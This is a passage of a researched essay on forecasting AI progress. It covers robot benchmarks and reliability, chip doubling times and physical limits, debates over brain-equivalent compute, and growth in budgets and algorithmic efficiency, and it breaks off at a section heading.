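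A factory would probably want a success rate much higher than 96%. If the figure applies to each bracket, a robot that places one every ten seconds makes a mistake about every four minutes. According to UA.News, Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the remaining gap would be difficult. Parada said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy on particular jobs and the ability to do many jobs.

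Robots succeed less often on more varied work. RoboChallenge tests different companies' models on real robots with 30 everyday tasks, such as placing objects and using tools. In January 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026) reported that the leading model, Spirit v1.5, succeeded 50.33% of the time and was the only one to pass 50%.

Researchers at Apple tested HALO, a control system that learned its movements in simulation, on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Yicai's *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026), a Chinese business news report, gives the results. In 360 trials of single tasks, in six real places that the team had not scanned or mapped beforehand, HALO succeeded 91% of the time. When the team combined tasks, the average fell to 70%, and it was 50% for a sequence of ducking under an obstacle, walking to a target and pushing a box. Chaining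 tasks usually lowers the success rate, because every step has to work. If three steps each work 91% of the time and fail independently, all three work 75% of the time.

### What a data centre adds

The big language models have far more computing behind them than any on-board network, so testing them on a robot shows what it gains from a data centre. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which nine of them controlled a simulated G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The models controlled the robot by writing code, and a separate program kept it balanced.

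OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought, and walking to a goal without disturbing the packages in the way. Every other model also succeeded at the walking task every time. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts.

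Most failures involved handling objects. The nine models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, though they knew it was fragile.

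Another simulated test, RoboDojo, suggests that extra computing power doesn't supply the missing skill. Some of its 42 tasks need precise movement, such as inserting tubes into a rack, and others need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, briefly had the highest average of all models. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that it excelled at the knowledge tasks and struggled with the precise ones, where the best specialised robot models beat it despite being small. If FLOP/s were the main obstacle to precise movement, Astra should have beaten them. The article also warns that Astra's rank depended on the mix of tasks, and that a couple more of the kind it was bad at might have put another model on top.

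Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern in their own tests. Language models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly, but could complete navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

Language models are getting better at controlling a simulated robot faster than improvements in chips could explain. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 46.1 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis's test. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 with the same simulated robot. The newer model may use more computing for each task, but chips had less than three months to improve.

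Better control software can help just as quickly. In an experiment by the group Robocurve, Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve added tools that let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands in a single response. Astra then succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median of 4 minutes. The average AI processing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72, equivalent to nearly four doublings of price-performance.

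Defenders of the compute argument can still point to speed. GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, and it is far too large to run on a robot. Suppose it needs three seconds per movement and the job allows a tenth of a second. It would have to run 30 times faster, or about five doublings if the speed comes from hardware alone. Computing power does limit a robot that needs the knowledge of a large model and the speed of a small one. Many robots use a planner that sends instructions to a fast local network because this avoids much of the problem.

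### Response time, hands, reliability and cost

Some of the delay comes from the internet connection. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, attributes language models' slow control of robots to slow thinking and limited internet speeds, and suggests that both problems can probably be overcome. Planners are getting faster. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its model runs four times as fast as much larger models when finding a moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average, which could still overfill a small cup.

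Hands are harder to judge. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects Google's own results for the model it released in July 2026. A robot with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a rubbish bag and 32% at a dustpan task. A different robot with simple two-fingered grippers picked up and placed objects in 74% of attempts, but its tasks were easier, so this doesn't prove that complicated hands are worse. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described the robots as slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

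Software seems to explain much of the clumsiness. Little more than three months later, Gemini Robotics 2.5 had success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the task, and the robot could tie a bow with five-fingered hands. People also operate robots by remote control to record examples for training. If a person can do a job through a robot's cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough for that job and the remaining problem is the software.

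Reliability is a problem even for a robot that has learned its task. If a job has ten steps and each works 96% of the time, the whole job works only 66% of the time, assuming failures are independent. For the whole job to work 99% of the time, each step has to work 99.9% of the time, which means failing 40 times less often.

Cost matters most for robots that rely on large language models. If a worker paid $25 an hour takes ten seconds to stand up three bottles, the labour costs about 7 cents. AI processing for Robocurve's improved system cost $12.72, about 180 times as much. Closing that gap through cheaper computing alone would take seven or eight doublings of price-performance. By contrast, a T5000 draws at most 130 watts, which costs about 2 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A model small enough to run on the robot therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of each task.

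### How much robot data there is, and what it buys

Language models learn from text people had already written, but almost nobody recorded robot movements before companies needed them. The 2.3 × 10^11 words that a language model learns from would take about 25 million hours to read aloud at 150 words a minute. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and machines handling real objects, about a hundredth as much, and it was adding 10,000 hours a week. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the shared sense of touch in Google's newest robot model comes from a Chinese dataset of 5,000 hours, about as many as a child spends awake in 15 months.

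More data makes robots better. Generalist AI found that its GEN-0 model's error on new tasks followed a power law, falling by the same factor with each tenfold increase in hours of training data. The company also found that networks with about a billion weights stopped improving with more data, while networks with 7 billion or more kept improving. So there may be a minimum size for a capable robot network, but Helix already has 7 billion weights and runs on board the robot.

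*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Fanqi Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a robot handles places and objects it has never seen. Its performance also followed roughly a power law, this time in the number of different environments and objects in the training data. Recording more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two simple tasks, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time in new surroundings.

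The exponent in such a law matters as much as the doubling time does in a compute forecast. If doubling the data halves the failures, a robot that fails 4% of the time needs 100 times as much data to fail only 0.04% of the time. If halving the failures takes ten times as much data, it needs more than four million times as much, which nobody could collect. So a robot that reaches 90% success in an afternoon could still take far longer to reach 99.9%, and the first result is little help in predicting how long.

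Results on narrow tasks are more encouraging. Benjie Holson, the roboticist Brooks quoted about towels, set humanoid robots a series of household challenges that he thought would require new kinds of hardware. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated what’s possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter without any force sensors. For each task, a person operated the robot remotely hundreds of times, and a model learned from the recordings. This counts against Brooks's claim that robots cannot be dexterous without touch data, at least for these tasks.

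Simulation is the other way to make up for the shortage of robot data. AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese robot maker, released more than 10,000 hours of synthetic data covering over 200 tasks. Google used its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate thousands of simulated trials from scenes recorded by real cameras. HALO shows that movements learned in simulation can work in real rooms, but Apple's researchers still had to write prompts and design key poses by hand for each new physical task, and some movements needed video or motion recordings of people. HALO also does worse in tasks with a lot of contact once an object leaves the camera's view, and the team lists touch sensing among the things to add.

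### Dettmers on robots

In his December 2025 essay, Dettmers says that robots learn according to scaling laws very similar to those of language models, but that data from the physical world is too expensive to collect and that world's details are too complex. He doesn't blame slow on-board computers. He also expects robots to have limited impact because he sees little work left, in factories or elsewhere, that is worth automating.

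The scaling studies support his claim about the shape of the curve, but his claim about expense is weaker. If an hour of recorded robot work costs $50 for the operator and the machine, matching the 25 million hours of text would cost about $1.3 billion, which is a lot for a start-up but much less than companies spend on a large AI data centre. That much data might still not be enough, since nobody knows whether robots need more hours than language models or fewer. Once a general model exists, each new robot may need little data of its own. Google DeepMind says its on-device VLA adapts to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

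He is right that many factories run with hardly any people, and that specialised machines beat humanoids at fixed, repeated movements. But Epoch AI notes in a review of autonomous robots that the large majority of industrial robots follow scripted or teleoperated routines. A script works when every part arrives in the same position, but the loose brackets at Mercedes-Benz did not. Infobae describes sorting them as repetitive, physically draining work, and says giving it to robots frees technicians for more complex assembly. So even a modern car plant still had jobs that its older machines could not do.

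His argument about value depends on how many tasks one robot can do. He says unloading his dishwasher takes him two minutes and he isn't sure he wants a robot for that. Two minutes a day is about 12 hours a year, worth $300 at $25 an hour. 1X, a maker of home robots, priced its first humanoid at $20,000 in 2025, so a robot that did only that chore would take more than 60 years to pay for itself. If it did an hour of chores a day, it would pay for itself in a little over two years, and sooner for someone who is too frail to do the chores and pays a carer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count cheap, good robots as a separate requirement for transformative AI and give it a 60% chance of being met by 2043.

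## Choosing a doubling time as chip progress slows

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think cheap robots are much likelier by 2043 than cheap computing for human-level AI, which they give only a 16% chance. One reason for the low estimate is that they expect chips to become at most about 100 times more efficient in 15 years, which is a doubling every 2.3 years. Whether this is too slow or too fast is hard to judge, because several features of a chip can double, each at its own rate, and some of the past decade's gains cannot be repeated.

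### The quantities that double

Moore's Law is about transistors per chip, and Nvidia's products still roughly follow it. The P100, from 2016, has 15.3 billion transistors and the B200, from 2024, has 208 billion, which is a doubling every 2.1 years. But the B200 is two pieces of silicon in one package, each with 104 billion transistors, and transistors per piece doubled only every 2.9 years. Nvidia kept up the pace partly by putting more silicon in each product, which costs more and draws more power.

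The formula for arrival dates uses FLOP/s. Epoch AI found that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. An earlier Epoch AI note put growth in raw operations per second at about 20% a year, or 3.8 years per doubling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives 60% a year since 2015, or 1.5 years per doubling. This fastest rate probably includes gains from shorter number formats and from circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication.

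For a buyer with a fixed budget, price-performance matters more than the speed of one chip. Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. For the period since 2023, Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. This measure grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). However, it rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because the 1.7-year figure depends so much on one product launch, it is a poor guide to the next 20 years.

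Performance per watt matters most for a battery-powered robot, and Epoch AI's figures for it conflict. The November 2026 overview gives leading chips an efficiency gain of about 40% a year and a doubling time of about 2.7 years, but 40% a year is a doubling every 2.1 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives two years. The overview also notes that the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a doubling every 2.5 years, so 2.7 years looks closer to the truth.

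Memory has improved more slowly than any of these. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that the memory bandwidth of AI chips doubled about every four years.

The table applies each rate to the 21 doublings that Dettmers counted from 2015.

| What doubles | Years per doubling | 21 doublings from 2015 end in |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per chip, fastest estimate | 1.5 | 2047 |
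| FLOP/s per dollar, since 2023 | 1.7 | 2051 |
| Transistors per packaged chip, P100 to B200 | 2.1 | 2059 |
| FLOP/s per chip, 16-bit numbers | 2.3 | 2063 |
| FLOP/s per dollar, since the early 2010s | 2.5 | 2068 |
| FLOP/s per watt | 2.7 | 2072 |
| Transistors per piece of silicon, P100 to B200 | 2.9 | 2076 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 | 2099 |

Dettmers's longer doubling time of three years is therefore reasonable for some of these quantities, but it's too long for price-performance, the natural measure for a company that wants to build one very large machine.

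### Why smaller transistors stopped saving so much power

Until the mid-2000s, each new generation of chips was faster as well as denser. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974, and engineers call the effect Dennard scaling. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of 1.4 and its voltage falls by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit on the chip and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. The energy of one switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance times the square of its voltage. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the squared voltage by a factor of 2, so each switch takes 2.8 times less energy. The chip can therefore do 2.8 times as many switches per second on the same power.

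It ended because the voltage could not keep falling. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs a change of at least 60 millivolts at its control terminal to cut its current tenfold. Switching it off properly means cutting the current at least 10,000-fold, which takes about a quarter of a volt, plus more for speed. At lower voltages, transistors leak current even when off. Sanders's doctorate was on devices that might beat the 60-millivolt limit, including magnetic, photonic and quantum ones. He and Allyn-Feuer see no real successor to the transistor.

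With the voltage fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch only 1.4-fold. Doubling the number of transistors then raises the chip's power use 1.4-fold, even at the same clock speed. One such generation every two years would double performance per watt every four years. Performance per watt has grown faster than that since 2010, so a good part of the improvement came from better designs and numbers with fewer bits.

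### Gains that can happen only once

Neural networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second, so designers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4. They also added tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. Epoch AI found that, compared with ordinary 32-bit numbers, the average chip ran about 8 times as fast on 16-bit numbers in tensor cores, 13 times as fast on 8-bit numbers and 18 times as fast on 4-bit numbers. It estimated that shorter formats gave a speedup equal to three to nine years of ordinary progress.

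Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings. Only two more are possible before a number has a single bit, and Epoch AI sees little or no room left in practice. Dettmers, whose best-known research is on running models with few bits, agrees. He thinks formats shorter than today's can only save memory by losing speed, or gain speed by using more memory. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) gives diminishing returns as one reason he left that field in 2024.

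A forecaster who extends the trend in chip speeds since 2016 therefore assumes that gains from using shorter numbers will continue. Epoch AI's 1.7-year doubling time mostly avoids this problem because it is based on each chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same as before.

### How much energy an operation must take

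Landauer's principle also limits energy efficiency, since erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. An Nvidia H100 does 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second for each watt, or about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. If an operation erases 16 bits, the H100 uses about 15 million times the minimum. That leaves room for about 24 doublings in energy efficiency, which would take about 64 years at 2.7 years each. A reversible computer could in principle use less energy than this minimum because it erases almost no bits.

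The practical limit is much closer. A switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy would make frequent errors because of thermal noise. To keep errors to one in 10^25, it needs about 80 times as much energy. If a 16-bit operation takes 1,000 switches, which is a rough guess, the practical minimum is about 1/3,000 of the H100's energy per operation. That leaves room for 11 or 12 doublings, which would take about 30 years.

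Chips also use energy to move data, and smaller transistors hardly help with that. Charging one millimetre of wire on a chip to one volt takes about 10^-13 joules, so moving a 16-bit number that far takes about twice the energy the H100 uses for a whole operation. The energy per millimetre stays much the same when the wire gets thinner. This is the physical basis for Dettmers's complaint, in a December 2025 essay, that forecasters treat computing as an abstract idea. A processor's caches are small memories all made with the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because data has further to travel. He says a designer could easily put 10 exaflops of arithmetic on one chip, but no memory could supply it with data.

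### Cannell's case that the brain is close to the limit

Jacob Cannell uses limits like these to predict an early date. He converted six orders of magnitude into two decades of progress for a case he rejects, in which the brain is far less efficient than physics allows. He argues that the brain is already about as efficient as is practical for any computer that erases bits.

Cannell's first argument is that a synapse does something harder than flipping a switch, because it scales a signal by a weight. In a rough calculation, electric charges arrive at random, so telling 256 signal levels apart takes at least about 256 × 256, or 65,000, charges. At one electronvolt each, that is a minimum of about 10^-14 joules. The brain runs on 20 watts and handles at least 10^13 to 10^14 arriving spikes a second. At the upper figure, it uses 2 × 10^-13 joules per spike, only about 20 times that minimum.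 His second argument is that sending a bit down a wire takes a minimum amount of energy per unit of length, close to what chips use today, and that the brain uses much of its energy on such signals.

If he is right, chips will match the brain's efficiency only near the end of Moore's Law and can't go far beyond it. But he estimates that the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, which would put that point close. At the low end, the brain does about 5 × 10^12 operations per second per watt, less than two doublings above the H100's peak. At the high end, the gap is about five doublings, or 14 years. With Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 operations a second, it would be 25 doublings.

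Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each spike. Cannell replied that Yudkowsky was comparing synapses with simple switches. In 2023 the pseudonymous author DaemonicSigil answered Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

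Both parts of Cannell's case have weaknesses. The synapse calculation depends heavily on the precision assumed. Real synapses are noisy and often fail to pass on a spike, and if they need only 16 levels instead of 256, the minimum energy falls 256-fold. The energy used by wiring depends more on voltage than on any law of nature. A wire at a tenth of a volt uses 100 times less energy than one at a full volt. Optical fibre carries bits for kilometres with little extra energy, although the parts that turn electrical signals into light are too bulky to connect neighbouring transistors. His critics are probably right that the brain is not at a fundamental limit, but that affects how far machines could surpass the brain and hardly changes when they will match it.

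### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest on how likely AGI was by 2043. Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. They read this as requiring wide deployment by 2043, so self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver would not count on their own. Both think AGI is possible and likely eventually, and Sanders worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

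They multiplied ten probabilities, each assuming that the steps before it had succeeded.

| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enough | 46% |
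| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%.

The compute argument comes in the third step. Using their high estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, they put current hardware about five orders of magnitude below the brain in both cost and energy efficiency. Closing that gap takes 16.6 doublings. They expect at most two orders of magnitude of improvement, or 6.6 doublings, within 15 years, mostly from better chip design. The other ten doublings, a factor of 1,000, would have to come from AGI needing less computing than a brain.

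Their 80% range extends four orders of magnitude above and below their brain estimate, so it includes that possibility. A bell curve of that width gives about a 17% chance of at least a 1,000-fold saving, close to their 16%. Centring the same curve on Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s raises the chance to about 79%, so the result of this step depends mostly on which brain estimate is used.

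Their chip forecast matters less, and the data roughly support it. At 2.5 years per doubling, the gain over 15 years is 1.8 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a rate of 0.17 orders of magnitude a year since 2023. At that rate, the gain is 2.6 orders of magnitude, and the 17% becomes 22%.

None of this changes the final probability much, because the paper's low figure comes mostly from the other nine steps. Using Carlsmith's brain estimate raises the probability from 0.4% to 2%, and it would be 2.5% if running an AGI cost nothing.

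### Whether multiplying the steps is fair

The multiplication is valid if every probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and say theirs would be unfair if it ignored other routes to AGI or used probabilities that don't assume earlier success. They believe they avoided both mistakes. For example, they assume that a world on course for AGI builds chip factories much faster than the world does today, and also that it faces a higher risk of war.

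The 16% is the hardest to defend on this point. By the third step, researchers have already invented AGI and taught it to learn faster than people. That would have been much easier if AGI needed little computing, because they could have run more experiments. Success in the first two steps therefore makes it more likely that AGI needs little computing. The authors say they adjusted their hardware forecast for earlier success, but their range for the computing AGI needs is still centred on the brain, and it could apply equally well if neither of the first two steps had happened.

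Small errors in the same direction also compound. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, which gives a combined probability of 0.4%. A mean of 80% would give 11%, and 90% would give 35%. Two authors who are too pessimistic about AI in general would probably be too pessimistic at most of the steps. If a reader raised the first five probabilities to 80%, 70%, 50%, 80% and 70% and kept the others, the result would be about 6%.

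That is still low, so the conclusion holds up fairly well for the paper's demanding target. It is much less informative about AGI that is expensive or has no body. The first two steps alone give a 24% chance that by 2043 researchers will have algorithms for AGI that learns faster than people.

### Dettmers and Fu on what is left in the chips

In his December 2025 essay, Dettmers defended his claim that GPUs peaked in performance per cost around 2018 by arguing that designers have since made only one-time improvements, such as shorter number formats and faster memory. He also argued that steady AI progress needs exponentially growing computing, because each equal improvement in a model multiplies the computing required by a constant factor. While chips also improved exponentially, AI companies could buy that growth at a roughly steady cost. Once chips stop improving, the cost has to grow exponentially,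 and he thought this would become physically infeasible in one or two years. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

The price data contradict the claim about 2018. In Epoch AI's figures, the 2025 Blackwell GB300 has about 3.6 times the peak performance per dollar of the 2020 A100. That is a doubling every 2.8 years, which is slower than the long-run average but still substantial progress. It is also close to the three years per doubling that Dettmers himself used in 2015. Shorter number formats don't explain the gain, because Epoch AI's measure removes their effect. But these are peak speeds, and programs that spend their time waiting for memory gain less.

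Dan Fu, a computer scientist who works at the University of California, San Diego, and the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), he argued that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that running a model often uses less than 10%. Better software and training in 4-bit numbers could recover much of the rest.

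That reserve can also be used only once. Going from 20% of peak to 100%, which nobody achieves, would add 2.3 doublings. Going from 20% to the 38% that the weather model reached on Aurora would add less than one, equal to about two years of progress at the long-run rate. Part of the reserve also comes from how people measure it. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, noted that Meta trained its largest Llama 4 model in 8-bit numbers, which double a chip's peak speed. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per GPU, which is 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak but 39% of its 16-bit peak. There is more room for improvement in running models than in training them. Going from 5% of peak to 40% would add three doublings, which would help make an AI cheaper than a worker.

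Fu also argued that existing models are a lagging indicator, because companies trained them on older chips. Events in 2026 support this. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that, according to Huang, OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Nvidia had announced those chips in 2024, about two years before a model trained on them appeared. Epoch AI estimates that the typical leading chip is still used to train frontier models nearly four years after its release. A slowdown in chips would therefore take years to show up in AI models, so the models of 2025 are weak evidence about whether chip progress has slowed.

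Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). According to the episode's notes, they still disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI agents had become very useful. Fu found them useful even for writing low-level GPU code, which he considers the hardest test. Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years of scaling extends to December 2027, so it cannot have failed yet. One of those two years has passed, and companies are still training larger models on newer chips.

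Neither essay gives much weight to other kinds of hardware. A commenter on Dettmers's essay objected that he had ignored memristors, which store a number as an electrical resistance and multiply by it in place, avoiding most of the data movement. They might be orders of magnitude more efficient, but no company was training large models on them, so a forecaster can't assign them a doubling time.

### What the chips of 2026 show

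Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, suggests that chips are still improving quickly. In *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the venture capital firm Wing calculates that low-precision computing per chip rose at least 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin, and memory bandwidth 11-fold. Over roughly six years, that is one doubling a year for computing and one every 1.7 years for bandwidth. Some of the computing gain comes from using shorter numbers, probably one doubling if Wing compared 8-bit with 4-bit arithmetic. Shorter numbers don't contribute to the bandwidth gain, which is more than twice as fast as the historical rate.

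Wing's main, less encouraging point is that a chip serving few users at once does only one or two operations for each byte it loads, although it is designed for 200 to 300. Over two decades, peak computing grew about 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth grew only 100-fold, doubling every three years. For programs that do so few operations per byte, the formula should use the bandwidth rate.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* has a new index of how well chips run AI models, which counts memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of the growth comes from buying more chips, but measuring only FLOP/s would miss a 1.8-fold gain, nearly one doubling in a single year. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 65% more of Google's chips, with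 twice as much total computing power, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful.

Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, so it can't yet show whether Rubin gives more performance per dollar. Nvidia's prices have risen with each generation, and a faster chip gives no more performance per dollar if its price rises in proportion to its speed.

### When the doubling time keeps growing

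A constant doubling time may be the wrong model for a technology approaching its limits. If price-performance now doubles in 2.5 years and each later doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, N doublings take 2.5 × (1.1^N − 1) ÷ 0.1 years.

| Doublings needed | Constant 2.5 years | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 years | 15 years |
| 10 | 25 years | 40 years |
| 21 | 53 years | 160 years |

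A slowdown of this kind adds about three years to a gap of five doublings and more than a century to a gap of 21. Even sceptics who expect chip progress to stall therefore need a high estimate of the brain's computing power to argue that human-level AI is far off.

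## Adding larger budgets and better algorithms

Counting compute doublings from better chips alone leaves out growth in budgets and improvements in algorithms. AI companies buy more chips every year and run them for longer, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation.

### Growth as a product of factors

The compute that goes into a model is the speed of one chip, times the number of chips, times the length of the run. The yearly growth factors therefore multiply:

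growth in training compute = growth in chip speed × growth in number of chips × growth in run length

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. It also reports that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and that chip speed in 16-bit arithmetic grows 1.36-fold a year. The remaining growth, a factor of about 2.6 a year, comes from using more chips. Measured in doublings per year, faster chips contribute about 0.4, longer runs 0.5 and more chips 1.4, so a forecast that counts only faster chips misses about four-fifths of the doublings.

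Splitting the same growth into spending and price-performance gives a similar result. The cost of the largest runs rises 3.5-fold a year and price-performance rises 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured 5-fold. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings.

Better algorithms add another factor. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the computation, every FLOP is worth three of the old ones. Researchers call the adjusted total effective compute:

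effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could change the economy, adds that better software makes all installed chips more productive, while benefiting from better hardware requires buying new chips.

### Where the rates come from

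AI companies rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from details such as the number and type of chips and the length of the training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that data has been scarce since 2024. The latest part of the trend is therefore the least certain.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs, including hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Growth has since sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

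Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. One method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Another is to fit a statistical model that links compute, capability and date. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects estimates made both ways. The table shows four of them and Ho's own guess. The first comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, the second from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, the third from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the fourth from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about the dangers of advanced AI.

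| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1.6 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 1.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.6 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 4.3 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 3.3 |

The ranges are wide because there is little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that one comparison to a full year gives a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold.

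MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has a related weakness. It fitted a line at each capability level and took a weighted average of the slopes to get 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks like a huge advance beside them. The lower estimates could also be too high. Whitfill argues that the 2024 study ignored differences between laboratories, and Ho concedes that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than his team estimated.

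### Twenty-one doublings in ten years

Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2010. At 4.5-fold growth, the midpoint, compute doubles 2.17 times a year, or about every five and a half months. Dettmers's 21 doublings then take 9.7 years, compared with 38 and 63 years at his two slower rates. Counted from his 2015 start, the doublings end in late 2024.

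This comparison slightly overstates the growth, because a longer run adds to the total FLOP without making the machine faster, and Dettmers compared machines by FLOP/s. Without the 1.4-fold annual growth in run length, the growth is 3.2-fold a year, and at that rate the 21 doublings take about 12.5 years. By Epoch AI's count, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace 21 doublings take just over 12 years.

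Counting gains in algorithmic efficiency shortens the wait further. If efficiency triples each year while compute grows 4.5-fold, 21 doublings take under six years. With Ho's tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, they take under four.

Algorithmic gains belong in the sum only if 10^21 FLOP/s is not a strict minimum. In that case, the forecaster has to decide which year's algorithms the brain figure assumes, because an efficiency gain is always relative to an earlier method. Nobody knows how a brain's FLOP compares with a FLOP in a neural network of 2015 or 2026, so every model that combines these factors, including the well-known one by Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, relies on a guess.

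### What a bigger budget does for one robot

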